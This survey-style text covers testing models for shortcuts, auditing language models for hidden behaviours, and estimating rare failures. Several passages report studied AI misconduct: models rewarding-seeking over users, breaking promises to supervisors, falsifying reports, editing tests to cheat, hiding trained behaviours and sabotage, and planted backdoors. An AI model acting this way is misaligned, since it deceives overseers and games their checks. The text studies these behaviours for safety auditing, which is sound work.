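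A further control would show whether the agent needs to choose its own experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse language models, describes a baseline in which researchers run a fixed set of experiments and give a language model all the results at once. The one-pass method in SAIA's evaluation was a weaker baseline because it received only the highest-scoring images, without results from generated or edited ones.

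*AnyBottle* (2026) still uses a MAIA agent to label the visual concepts inside a network, and instructs it to conclude after 25 rounds. The instructions recommend trying one to three prompts or edits at a time. This limits the computation in each step, but an agent that stops as soon as it is confident could again base its conclusion on very few images.

Newer language models will probably plan better experiments than GPT-4V or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but the image tools may limit their results. MAIA's descriptions improved when Rott Shaham and colleagues gave it a better image generator without changing the language model.

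## Testing language models with generated prompts

Text is easier to edit cleanly than a photograph, because a writer can change one word without changing the others. Researchers used such edits to separate cues well before language models could write the tests. HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, is designed for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, a second sentence whose words all appear in the first usually does follow, so a model can score well by checking for shared words. HANS contains many pairs in which that check gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. BERT did well on ordinary test pairs but got most of these pairs wrong.

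Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2020, start from existing test examples. Experts make a small edit to each one, usually changing the correct answer, and models often do markedly worse on the edited versions. HANS and contrast sets both depend on people, because someone had to suspect the shortcut before HANS could be built to test for it, and an expert has to write each edit in a contrast set.

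### Having a model write the pairs

*UNMASK* used a language model to remove suspected patterns from sentences. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) also automates the choice of which patterns to suspect. A language model proposes concepts that might influence a decision and, for each one, writes versions of the inputs that differ in that concept. A statistical test checks whether the decisions change. The method discards any concept that the tested model mentions in its written reasoning, so a person reading that reasoning would miss the biases that remain.

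Across three decision tasks and seven models, the method found the gender and race biases in hiring that researchers had found by hand. It also found new biases, including ones related to fluency in Spanish, proficiency in English and the formality of the writing. Some of these may be legitimate, since many jobs require good English. Formality is hard to vary alone, because more formal text tends to be longer and use rarer words.

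Generated pairs are especially useful for testing reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers, and any shortcut it learns can spread to every chatbot trained with it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used GPT-4o to generate 1,000 counterfactual pairs for each of two suspected preferences, one for long answers and one for vague answers. Its data include answers that GPT-4o rewrote twice. The second rewrite can serve as a control, because comparing two rewritten answers cancels out the changes that rewriting makes to any text.

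*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses such edits for repair. It takes a pair of answers that people have ranked, leaves the preferred one alone, and adds the suspected cue to the rejected one with as few changes as possible. Suppose a reward model's score is the quality of the answer plus 1.5 if the answer compliments the user. If the preferred answer has quality 2 and the rejected one has quality 1, the model ranks them correctly and has little reason to change. Adding a compliment raises the rejected answer's score to 2.5, so the model now ranks it first. The standard training loss for such a pair is

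−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where r is the score and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss rises from 0.31 to 0.97, and training reduces it partly by lowering the weight on compliments. But if compliments appear only in rejected answers, the model could learn to mark down every answer that contains one. Adding them to some of the preferred answers as well would guard against this.

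### Separating what the grader wants from what users want

Some cues lead to the same output in nearly every ordinary test. Developers train many language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The resulting model might do what its users and developers want, or it might do whatever it expects a grader to reward. If the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the outputs are the same, just as a model that uses shape and one that uses background give the same answer for a cow on grass. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking and describe a way to measure it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

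The simplest test is to put a conflict in the prompt. In one example, a user asked for an odd number while a stray note described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a version of OpenAI's o3 model answered 4. But a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives an example in which gpt-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code the way users would want.

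Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model had learned about the grader instead of changing the prompt. They fine-tuned two copies of the model (trained them a little further) on thousands of generated articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. Unlike an ordinary counterfactual pair, which gives one model two different inputs, this test gives two versions of the model the same input.

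The documents have to describe two parties because of what happened when they described only one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions. The preference of any one party could influence the model in this way, so the test couldn't show which party the model was trying to please. With two opposed parties, the measure is

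R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

where R is how often the model's code has the style f. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the users. A gap near zero could come from a model that follows both equally or one that ignores both.

For coding styles, the researchers report the gap as a difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the style appears. A rise from 90% to 99% is 2.4 in log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 59% is 0.36, although both are nine percentage points. This scale keeps a gap from looking small just because the style was already very common.

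They applied the method to four stages of an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Besides the grader and users, the documents could describe OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, which served as a control. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each stage, one for each combination of six pairings of these parties, three coding styles and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late stages for every pairing that included the grader, and changed comparatively little for the others. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

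A second experiment tested honesty. Each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often each model broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
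| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke promises about as often before reading any of the documents, so it would be wrong to conclude that they taught it to. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, which cut the rate to 9%. In the early model, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because they mention honesty and promises so often. The late model also showed a much larger gap than the early one on a second task, which tempted it to falsify reports to a regulator.

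Later models may absorb the documents better. The small gaps between the other parties don't fully rule this out, because better absorption might multiply every gap, and a gap near zero would stay near zero. Højmark and colleagues considered this and several other explanations and judged that none adequately accounted for the results.

They also checked the method on models with known aims. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open language model, each to please one party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the three other evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, possibly because the original model already did. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two more models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. After they learned to cheat, the average gap in the grader's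 favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. If a new model shows no gap, it might not be reward-seeking, or the fine-tuning might have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably, and the models often failed to recall the documents during a task. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run.

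### From an internal direction to a question

The tests above start from a suspicion that someone can put into words. Examining a model's internals can suggest other possibilities to test with prompts. In 2025, Anthropic built an agent that investigates a language model using chat, interpretability tools and searches of its training data. In one example, the interpretability tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with the model.

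Anthropic tested the agent on a game it had earlier given to human teams, which involved investigating a model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models and to hide that aim. The three teams with access to the model and its training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It often fixed on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If each run succeeds 13% of the time independently, at least one of four runs will succeed 43% of the time. Much of the improvement could therefore come from extra attempts, though this would still require a way to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones.

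Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning the game. But Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, so it may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model. Two other agents, one that writes tests for a given behaviour and one that looks for problems in hundreds of conversations, also did well on models with known behaviours. The second found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many conversations it flagged.

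Behaviour that a model doesn't try to hide is easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an auditing agent on five models. Together they identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic openly and did not flag either of the two harmless ones.

### AuditBench

Testing tools on one target model can't show which ones help in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally, so it relies on the user's employer, which is irrelevant to the task. Others have a general tendency, such as always flattering the user, that doesn't depend on any particular cue.

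Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained all of them not to admit the behaviour. The milder version of this training used answers rewritten so that they didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger version also penalised the original answers that did. There are four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of learning method and concealment training.

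The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. It investigated each target 16 times with each configuration, for 11,648 runs in total. At the end of each run it listed ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
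|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three ways of prompting outside ordinary chat, with prompts by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with varied prompts by an auxiliary model | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The same three ways of prompting were almost useless when the agent wrote the prompts, but they became the best tools when an auxiliary model wrote many varied ones. Most of the improvement was on models trained on documents. The best of the three, which has the target continue plain text, reached 87% on these models when their concealment training was milder and 83% when it was stronger. Because these models had learned from text in a similar format, the tool may have led them to repeat parts of their training documents rather than exhibit the behaviour.

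The five white-box tools read or altered the target's activations. Their average results depended heavily on how the target had been trained:

| How the target learned the behaviour | Concealment training | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Demonstrations | Milder | About the same, near 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
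| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

One tool pulls down the white-box average in the first row. Altering activations to make answers more honest lowered success on those targets by 11 points, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51%. Some black-box tools still did much better on the same targets. Models with demonstrations and stronger concealment training were the hardest, and no tool raised success on them by more than 2.1 points.

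A single tool could still make a large difference for a particular behaviour. Using chat alone, the agent identified a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed directions related to regulation and government, it identified the bias in 8. No white-box tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. The agent succeeded by having the target write users' messages, because some of the users the target invented worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the targets with milder concealment training.

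With ten guesses, an agent that never spoke to the target would sometimes be right just by listing common faults, such as flattery and excessive agreement. That agent's success rate would be a useful baseline.

### Why useful evidence often doesn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the agent's success rate. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and propose three explanations for it.

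Agents may underuse a good tool. In two-thirds of runs where they could have the target model continue plain text, they never did. Having an auxiliary model write the prompts removes this problem, because one request from the agent then produces many tests.

Misleading evidence can also distract the agents. After the researchers altered activations to make a target more honest, it often claimed to have faults it did not have, and agents spent their time investigating these. With Petri's conversations, agents recognised a model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but recognised one that puts animal welfare first in 37 runs, compared with 60 without them. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions of their own.

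Even with the right evidence, agents often fail to form the right hypothesis. One target model wrote code that passed only the specific tests it had been given. A sparse autoencoder showed directions related to programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger agent would probably use the tools better. It might also do better with chat alone, so any tool's advantage over chat could grow or shrink.

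### What AuditBench implies about white-box methods

The results started an argument on the forum LessWrong, under the announcement of *AuditBench*. One commenter had expected white-box tools to have an unfair advantage, because the concealment training had targeted only black-box questioning. The white-box tools mostly did no better than black-box ones, which the commenter considered very surprising and meaningful evidence against using interpretability in audits.

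Another commenter largely agreed but drew a narrower conclusion. In their view, the evidence counts against current white-box methods and the progress researchers have made with them, but much better, untried methods may exist. Because so much work has already gone into the search, they considered it still some evidence against looking for those methods.

How the white-box tools collected their data supports the narrower conclusion. Sparse autoencoders and two other tools read the target's activations on the same 50 general prompts. A behaviour that appears only when the user works at Anthropic may leave little trace in those activations. The most successful black-box tools used varied prompts, which the agent could direct with a hint. Running the sparse autoencoder on those varied prompts would be a fairer comparison and would show whether internal evidence adds anything once the inputs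 are good enough.

However, these targets might have been unusually well suited to white-box tools. Each had a single behaviour added by brief fine-tuning, and earlier work suggests that such training changes a small part of the model that is fairly easy to interpret. A problem that arose gradually over a long training run could be harder to find.

### Comparing a model with a reference model

If fine-tuning added the behaviour, a comparison with the model from before fine-tuning can reveal it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, give both models the same ordinary web text and compute, for each possible next token v after a passage x,

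Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the original

Researchers can compare a language model before and after fine-tuning by listing the tokens whose logits rise most at each point in a text, then counting which tokens appear on these lists most often. For example, fine-tuning a model on documents about baking might raise the logit of "cake" after a sentence about the weather from −4 to −1, while the most likely word has a logit of 10. The model would almost never write "cake" there, but the rise of 3 would stand out, especially if it recurred in thousands of unrelated sentences.

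The method needs only logits, not activations or weights. In models with many hidden biases, one pass over ordinary text found tokens related to more than a third of the biases, though a related token is only a hint. For one model trained on false facts about cakes and Python code, a version of the method that groups tokens by topic separated baking from programming. It also produced a group made up almost entirely of fragments in capitals, which came from the headings of the training documents and revealed nothing about the model's behaviour.

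*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* describes a white-box version that splits the change in each weight matrix into components and keeps only the strongest. The unconfirmed hypothesis is that the strongest component carries the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones carry the training to conceal it. The resulting model answers 15 general questions, and an agent then makes ten guesses, as in AuditBench. The agent succeeded with 85–98% of the AuditBench models trained on documents but only 18–38% of those trained on demonstrations. The agent was GPT-5, a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5, so the weight comparison may not account for all of its success. On the earlier model with 52 biases, keeping only the strongest component revealed none of the biases, and keeping three components revealed three biases.

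Access to weights may not be necessary for this. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that a black-box method based on differences in logits matched the weight comparison. The method also worked without the original model, using a version prompted to behave safely as the reference. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model comparing two models did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described the differences more abstractly.

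Another 2026 method has the fine-tuned model continue short fragments of ordinary text, then picks out the continuations that are much more likely under that model than under a reference model. With these continuations, an agent identified 73% of AuditBench's hidden behaviours on average, more than with any tool in the original benchmark. Many of these supposedly hidden behaviours therefore show up in text unrelated to them, which makes the benchmark easier than an audit of a model that conceals its behaviour well. An unrelated reference model worked nearly as well as the original one. The method failed on some models trained to underperform deliberately.

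These comparisons, like DeepXplore, can't reveal a shortcut that both models share. To find one, an auditor would need two prompts that differ in the suspected cue.

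## What a set of generated tests can and cannot establish

Suppose a tester replaces the grass behind a cow with sand and the network's answer changes. To conclude that the network relies on the background, the tester has to assume that the new image still shows a cow and that only the background changed. The tester also needs a random sample of images to estimate how often the background misleads the network. Concluding that the network relies on no other cue requires a search that would have found one if it existed.

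### Are the test images valid?

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. They ran five generators until a classifier had mislabelled 100 handwritten digits, 100 house numbers and 20 ImageNet pictures from each, except that they didn't use DeepJanus on ImageNet because it needs a simplified description of the picture. The digits all started as a 5 and the ImageNet pictures as a pizza. A group of 220 people then said what they saw in the images, with two people judging each image.

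A valid image can still be a false alarm. If the generator has turned the 5 into a 1 and the classifier outputs "1", the classifier is right. The table therefore gives both the percentage of images that were valid and the percentage of valid images that kept their original label. It leaves out images on which the two people disagreed.

| Generator | What it changes | Digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
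|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, slightly | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| SINVAD | Latent coordinates | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | A generator's inner activations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Curves that describe the strokes | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

A raw count of failures can be very misleading, as it was for SINVAD's house numbers. The two people agreed on 74 of the 100 images and judged 67 of those valid, but only about six still showed a 5. This is partly because SINVAD looks for images near a decision boundary, which Kang and colleagues had found people took longer to judge.

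The house numbers were also hard to read before they were altered. DLFuzz adds only slight noise, yet half of its valid house-number images no longer matched their original labels. Ratings of the unaltered images would show how many of those mismatches the edits caused. DLFuzz had the most valid images overall, but testing with faint noise reveals little about which features a network uses.

Software can screen images with less human effort. Riccio and Tonella tried two validators that learn to reconstruct the training images and reject any picture they reconstruct badly. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time. They accepted every ImageNet picture, including some that people saw as a meaningless patchwork, and rejected many legible digits because the background was not perfectly black. Neither validator checks whether the label has changed.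 Such a validator might also reject a picture of a cow on sand because the training data contained few like it.

Better generators help in some cases but not all. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same search with three types of generator and had 364 people judge the results. The table shows how many misclassified images were valid and kept their label, at the larger of two step sizes. Images on which the two judges disagreed count against the generator. GANs are the family of generators that includes StyleGAN.

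| Task | Variational autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model had the highest share of usable images on CIFAR-10 and pizzas but the lowest on handwritten digits and house numbers. Making the initial steps a tenth as large raised that share in some cases and lowered it in others.

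Another way to get more valid images is to keep the generator close to what it usually produces. StyleGAN turns its random starting numbers into an intermediate list w, in a latent space called W, before it draws anything. Truncation moves w towards its average w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Truncation with ψ = 0.6 moves every coordinate to 60% of its original distance from the average. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, applied truncation to Mimicry and had two people check 25 images per setting. Lowering ψ from 1 to 0.6 raised the share of valid images from 44% to 80% on handwritten digits and from 52% to 68% on CIFAR-10. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the share rose from 92% to 100% at the best settings. The CIFAR-10 gain is only four images out of 25, which could easily be due to chance.

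Truncation also made the images more alike, which is a drawback when looking for shortcuts. If the average cow stands on grass, moving every image towards the average makes a cow on sand even rarer.

### Did anything else change?

An image can be valid and keep its label even though the edit changed more than the tester intended. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) measured how well StyleGAN2 separates features in *StyleSpace Analysis*. They generated 500,000 faces, scored each with classifiers for attributes such as grey hair and smiling, and tested how well each latent coordinate predicted each attribute. A disentanglement score of 1 means that each coordinate captures at most one attribute. The random starting numbers scored 0.31, the W space 0.54, and the style channels 0.75. Chen and colleagues therefore built DETECT on style channels, but acknowledged that the separation isn't perfect.

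The score of 0.75 summarizes thousands of coordinates, so it does not mean that three-quarters of edits are clean. It covers only the 31 attributes that had a classifier and appeared often enough. In a second comparison, on different images, the style channels scored 0.63. Wu and colleagues also looked for single channels that control a chosen attribute and found none for 10 of 26 attributes, including "young" and "high cheekbones".

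Some of this mixing comes from the training data. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced StyleGAN, explains that a generator has to produce each combination of features about as often as it appears in the training data, so the generator's starting numbers cannot fully separate the features. A generator trained on few images of cows on sand may therefore make the animal more like a camel as it makes the ground sandier.

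Diffusion models can also introduce unintended objects. When Liao and Chen used one to replace the backgrounds of photographs in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, it sometimes put fish in the sea or an insect on a flower. Fish and insects were among the nine classes the tested networks had to recognise, so a changed answer could have been a correct response to the new object.

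The cow-and-camel example shows how a leak can mislead in either direction. The earlier model has logit 0.5s + 2b, and a second model uses only shape, with logit 2.5s. Both give a cow on grass a logit of 2.5, so with the earlier threshold of 40%, a logit shift of more than 1 counts as reliance.

| Model | Intended edit | Leak | Logit after a clean edit | Logit after the leaking edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
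| 2.5s | Grass to sand | s falls from 1 to 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5s + 2b | Cow to camel | b falls from 1 to −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

In the first row, the logit shifts by 1.25, so the tester concludes that the model relies on the background, even though the model ignores it. In the second row, the model answers "camel" and so seems to have recognised the animal. With a clean edit, the tester would have seen the failure, because the model would still have answered "cow".

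### Checking an edit

One check is to make the same change by a different method. Liao and Chen cut the object out and paste it onto a photograph that contains none of the nine classes. This preserves the animal's shape but can produce unnatural edges, which they reduce by blending. If pasting and a generator shift the logit by a similar amount, neither unnatural edges nor a changed shape is as likely to explain the shift. For the shape-only model, pasting the animal onto sand would leave the logit at 2.5, and the disagreement with the generator's 1.25 would reveal the problem. Comparing two generators trained on the same photographs is a weaker check, because both may make the same unintended changes.

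Testers can also try to measure the leak. To compute their Attribute Dependency score, Wu and colleagues run classifiers for the attributes that the edit was not meant to change, before and after the edit. They divide each change in logit by that logit's usual spread and average the results. The score covers only attributes that have a classifier, and the classifiers may themselves rely on shortcuts. If a classifier for cow shape partly detects grass, its logit would change whenever the grass changed, even if the cow's shape did not, and the score would count this as a leak. Checking only that the intended feature changed, as DiDAE does, would catch neither leak in the table.

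A placebo edit goes through the same procedure without changing the suspected feature, for example by replacing the grass with different grass. If replacing the grass with sand lowers the logit by 1.25 and replacing it with new grass lowers it by 1.1, most of the effect comes from the editing itself. But the new grass would not reveal an unintended change that occurs only when the generator draws sand. DeGrave and colleagues used random patches as the placebo when they tested X-ray markers.

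Relabelling catches edits that change the correct answer, such as most of SINVAD's house numbers. It would miss the leak in the first row of the table, because an animal with s = 0.5 still looks more like a cow than a camel. Using a vision-language model to relabel can cost less than paying people, but if the model also recognises cows by grass, it may label a cow on sand as a camel, and the failure would be missed.

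Even with clean edits, the tester must still choose which backgrounds to use. Liao and Chen found that choosing them at random could make the same network look different from one run to the next. They instead use records of which objects tend to appear together to choose backgrounds that differ in meaning from the original scene by varying amounts. This gives more consistent judgments, but the backgrounds still aren't a random sample of those the network will be used on.

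### From a failure to a failure rate

A failure found by optimisation proves that failures exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. A gradient search might produce a thousand failing images that a camera would never record. To estimate a failure rate, the tester has to define a population, such as the photographs a farm's cameras take in a year, each paired with a copy on a randomly chosen background, and then draw pairs from it at random.

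Suppose 300 random pairs produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent pairs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1%. For small p, it is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million pairs without a failure.

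This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The pairs are independent.** If the 300 pairs are ten edits of each of 30 photographs, and edits of the same photograph always pass or fail together, there are really only 30 tests. The bound is then 9.5%.
- **The oracle catches every failure.** If it catches only half, the bound on the true rate doubles to about 2%.
- **The tester fixed the number of pairs and the feature in advance.** A tester who checks 20 features and wants all 20 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence has to use 0.05/20 in the formula, which also gives about 2%.
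- **The population stays the same.** A bound for summer photographs says little about winter.

The 95% describes the method, which gives a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this network's rate is below 1%.

### Estimating rare failures

Random sampling is hopeless for very rare failures, but a tester can sample them more often and correct for it afterwards. This is called importance sampling. If p(x) is how often input x occurs in the population and q(x) is how often the tester draws it, each failure counts with weight p(x)/q(x):

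failure rate = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x) × (1 if x fails, 0 if not)]

Suppose one photograph in 10,000 shows a cow on sand, and the network gets 80% of these wrong and everything else right. A random sample of 1,000 photographs would probably contain no cow on sand. If the tester instead makes half of the 1,000 photographs cows on sand, the network gets about 400 wrong. Each error is weighted by the normal frequency of cows on sand divided by their frequency in the test, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated error rate is 400 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00008, which is correct. The tester has to know how common cows on sand are to calculate this weight.

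Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea on small language models with one, two or four layers. They counted an output as a "failure" when the model's top prediction was a chosen token, which happened for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion samples, then limited each estimator to 65,536 runs. One of their importance samplers uses gradients to replace tokens, much as GCG does. They point out that any method of searching for failures can become an estimator in this way if the weights can be calculated.

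An alternative to importance sampling can estimate how often a model would produce a chosen token without finding an input that makes it do so. It records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns n real activations into n² artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. Importance sampling was more accurate, but both methods beat ordinary sampling.

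Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapted a method called multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Give each sample a score s that reaches τ when the failure occurs, and set levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to τ. Then

P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × …

At each level, the method discards the samples that fall short, copies the rest, and varies the copies slightly so that some may reach the next level. If a tenth of the samples pass each of eight levels, the estimated probability is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million.

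Parulekar and Liu vary activations instead of text, because searches over text often find no failures for the rarest tokens and so give an estimated rate of zero. Their result therefore depends on an assumed distribution of activations. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method was more accurate than recombining parts on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombining could do better because it tends to overestimate. An estimator that tends to overestimate may be the better choice for a safety check.

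*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the risk of a behaviour when a model answers far more queries than anyone can test. It takes the probability that each test query elicits the behaviour and extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities.

None of these experiments measured reliance on a feature. Wu and Hilton's inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and each output was a single token. Estimating how often a model relies on a shortcut would require a realistic population of counterfactual pairs. Wu and Hilton's approach could still apply if someone can specify that population and write the oracle as a program.

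### When a search finds nothing

A failure may exist even if a search does not find it, because the result depends on the generator, starting point and budget. The generator may be unable to produce the relevant feature, or the gradient may contain no information about it, as with the multi-token passwords that EPO and GCG never recovered. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. No practical search will find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hashes as random.

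Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, in some cases even with full access to the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on a more common kind of backdoor, planted only through the labels of the training data. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, some with the trigger and some without, can repeat the attacker's training procedure to learn the rule that activates the backdoor. But a defender who is generating tests to find such examples doesn't have them yet. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently in use.

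For ordinary shortcuts, a tester can find out how much an unsuccessful search is worth by running the same search on similar networks with planted triggers. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a network relies on some unknown shortcut, and the search finds half of the planted triggers. If it then finds nothing in the real network, the chance falls to

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18%

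Planted triggers may be easier to find than natural shortcuts, so the real detection rate could be lower. If the search finds a fifth of natural shortcuts, the chance falls only to 26%.

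## Comparison with attribution methods

Every test described so far changes an input and checks whether the output changes. An attribution method instead takes a single input and scores how much each part contributed to the output. For a photograph, the result is usually a heatmap that highlights the pixels with the highest scores. Attribution methods are attractive for finding shortcuts because they don't require a generator or a guess about what to vary. But they measure something different from counterfactual tests, and the results can conflict.

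### Three ways to assign credit

Gradient saliency scores each feature by its slope, ∂f/∂x_j, where f is the network's output and x_j is the value of feature j. The slope describes how the output responds to very small changes around the input.

Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies it by the distance the feature travels:

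(x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. The version for networks, SHAP, switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and credits each feature with the change it causes. Because the order matters, it averages over all possible orders:

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

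Here p is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out j, and v(S) is the average output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. The p features form 2^p sets, so for large inputs the software has to sample them.

In the cow-and-camel model, with logit 0.5s + 2b, a cow on grass (s = 1, b = 1) gets these scores:

| Method | Baseline | Shape | Background |
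|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 0.5 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley | camel on sand | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley | camel on grass | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the model relies on the background more than on shape, but the background gets an attribution of zero because it is the same in the input and the baseline. For the same reason, integrated gradients with an all-black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the baseline as one of five mathematical choices that distinguish attribution methods.

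Shapley values can also reveal reliance that a single edit would miss. The earlier model with logit 2·max(s, b) outputs "cow" if the image contains either a cow or grass, so changing only the background of a cow on grass has no effect. With a camel on sand as the baseline, Shapley values give shape and background 2 points each. The background gets credit because the calculation includes a camel on grass, which a tester who changed only the background would not have tried.

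### Equal scores, opposite effects

The single-feature models f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the feature a score of 1 in both models, because the scores must add up to the change in output. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.88.

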